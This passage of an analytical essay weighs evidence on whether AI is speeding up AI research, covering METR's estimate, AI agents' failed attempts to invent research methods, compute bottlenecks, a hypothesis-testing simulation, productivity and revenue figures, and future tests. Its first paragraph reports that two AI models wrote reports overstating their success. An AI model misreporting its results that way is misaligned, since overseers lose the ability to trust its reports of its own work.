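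The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their success. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent.

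The standard was high, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and most ideas in machine learning don't. A human team that had to invent an equally good method on the same budget might well have failed too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task. Still, AI would have to do this kind of research by itself in an intelligence explosion, and it was far from doing so in this test.

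In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using a different method. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had already chosen their own approach to each question, which may have made them harder to please.

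These failures fit METR's estimate better than they seem. If programming and running experiments take up most of a researcher's week, a machine that does both can roughly double the pace while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Those two jobs would then become the bottleneck, like the laboratory tests in the drug company's project. On this reading, the acceleration would level off until AI learned to do those jobs too.

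### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If each experiment takes a fixed amount of computing power, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run theirs.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper and researchers' pay rose. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, the two are good substitutes, but if the mix stayed about the same, more of one is of little use without more of the other.

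The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, depended on how computing was measured. Using raw computing power, σ was about 2.6, which means that labour could replace computing fairly easily. Another version assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest current models. Because those models grew enormously, the number of such experiments a company could run grew much less than its raw computing power. The estimate of σ then fell to about zero, which would make computing a strict bottleneck.

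Their data cannot decide between the two versions, since they cover only four companies and end before AI was doing much research. But the choice makes an enormous difference. The table shows how much faster research goes if AI multiplies research labour while computing stays fixed, assuming that the two matter equally at the start:

| Research labour multiplied by | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.6 |
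|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no gain | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 | no gain | 1.98 times | 10 times | 36 times |
| 1,000 | no gain | 2.0 times | 32 times | 332 times |

If METR is right that AI caused most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, the column for σ = 0 looks wrong. The other columns are all still possible. With σ at 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace, so the acceleration would be nearly over, while with σ at 2.6 it would have hardly begun.

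Researchers can also learn to use computers more efficiently, for instance by finding small experiments whose results carry over to large models. An automated researcher might be good at this, which would weaken the bottleneck. The four companies' past spending can't show how far such savings could go.

Outside computing, physical tests could matter more than either chips or labour. Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Simulated researchers choose hypotheses to test, and more intelligence makes them likelier to choose one that works. If β is the chance that a researcher picks out the best hypothesis, and otherwise chooses at random from a pool in which a share r would work, the chance of success on each test is

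β + (1 − β)·r

A regular researcher has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9. If half the available ideas would work, the superintelligent researcher is only 1.7 times as fast as the regular one. If one idea in ten would work, it is 4.8 times as fast. With these values of β, it can never be more than nine times as fast.

In the simulation, even a researcher that chose perfectly needed about nine tests. If a digital test takes an hour and a physical one takes a hundred hours, the digital project finishes the same day and the physical project takes more than five weeks. Compulsory approvals slow the best researchers most, because they lose little time to anything else. In the digital case, ten steps that needed approval cut the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the regular one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

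The simulation supports the idea that software will improve quickly while medicine and materials will not. But Luuk assumes that intelligence affects only which hypothesis is chosen, not how long a test takes. Scientists also design quicker tests, replace some with computer models and run many at once.

### What economic statistics can and can't show

US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). That is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s, so it is no sign of a boom.

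AI may have raised productivity even if the published figure doesn't show it. Output per hour also depends on equipment, the mix of industries and the state of the economy. If AI had added half a percentage point while trade disputes and an ageing workforce took half a point away, the published figure would have been the same as if neither had had any effect. Companies may also spend a year reorganising and training staff before they gain anything, which lowers measured productivity at first. To measure AI's contribution, economists would need to know how the economy would have grown without it, and no statistic records that.

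Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that total output grew much faster, at an annual rate of 4.3%. That is about 1.1% in three months. The government had raised its earlier estimate because of consumer spending and business investment, much of it in AI. But a new data centre counts towards output when companies build it, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it, so this kind of growth is evidence that investors expect AI to be useful.

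According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The increase equals about 1% of the American economy. Its effect on American output was smaller because the companies also build abroad and import many of the chips. Spending on this scale makes the hypotheses harder to test, because the general friction hypothesis predicts rapid AI progress as long as spending keeps growing.

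Share prices also measure something different from AI progress. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November and ended that day about 12% below its October record, while an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and new political obstacles to data centres, none of which implies that AI had stopped improving. METR published its estimate of doubled progress on the same day that the Nasdaq fell. AI could even transform the economy and still disappoint shareholders, if competition forced prices down and most of the benefit went to customers.

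AI companies' sales come closer to measuring diffusion, because customers must think the product is worth paying for. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026, it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. This is far faster than electricity spread, and is evidence against the view that adoption will take decades in every field.

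But growth in a total can speed up when nothing in it does. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has sales of $10 billion that triple every year, and another has sales of $1 billion that grow tenfold:

| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | – |
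| 1 | $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | 3.6 times |
| 2 | $90 billion | $100 billion | $190 billion | 4.8 times |
| 3 | $270 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,270 billion | 6.7 times |

Neither company's growth has accelerated. The total grows faster only because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Revenue also doesn't measure how much more customers produce, since a firm that is only trying out AI pays the same price as one that has reorganised around it.

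### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

Repeating METR's study in a year or two would be the most useful test, provided computing power kept growing at about the same rate. If the pace of progress stayed at twice the old rate, that would look like a one-time increase from reasoning models, which is consistent with general friction. Four years at that pace would bring eight years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubled every year, from twice the old rate in the first year to sixteen times in the fourth, the same four years would bring thirty years' worth.

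A fall in investment would be a harsher test of the two hypotheses. If the slump in AI shares led companies to cut their spending in 2027, models would soon improve more slowly under general friction. Under the two-speed hypothesis, automated researchers would keep finding better methods on the chips companies already own. The outcome would again depend heavily on σ, because if σ is low, the shortage of new chips would slow progress under either hypothesis.

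Reports from other companies would also help. If DeepMind's index began rising faster without extra computing power, Anthropic's acceleration would look less like a result of one firm's circumstances or the choice of starting date. If rivals with similar AI tools kept reporting steady progress, METR's result would need a local explanation.

Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 according to how far AI automates it. The lowest ratings matter more than the average, because people would remain the bottleneck if choosing research questions and judging results stayed near 0 for years, even if every other task reached 5. Success in new versions of Owen and Bye's test, using human methods that the models had not seen, would be strong evidence that this bottleneck was disappearing.

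Outside the AI companies, backlogs would be more informative than national statistics. If AI invents faster than society can absorb, promising drugs should pile up ahead of clinical trials, and engineers should have more new materials than they can test. If the general friction explanation is right, trials would have no unusual backlog, because too few good candidates would reach them. Poor candidates could also create a long backlog, so the success rate in trials would matter as much as the number waiting.

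National productivity data could still rule out slow diffusion. American output per hour grew 2.8% a year during the fastest half-century in Robert Gordon's record. If it grew 5% a year for several years, outside a recovery from a recession, that would mean companies were absorbing AI much faster than they absorbed electricity, and both hypotheses would be wrong about diffusion.

AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. Flat scores on an old benchmark in 2028 would therefore be poor evidence of general friction, unless newer and harder tests also showed progress slowing.
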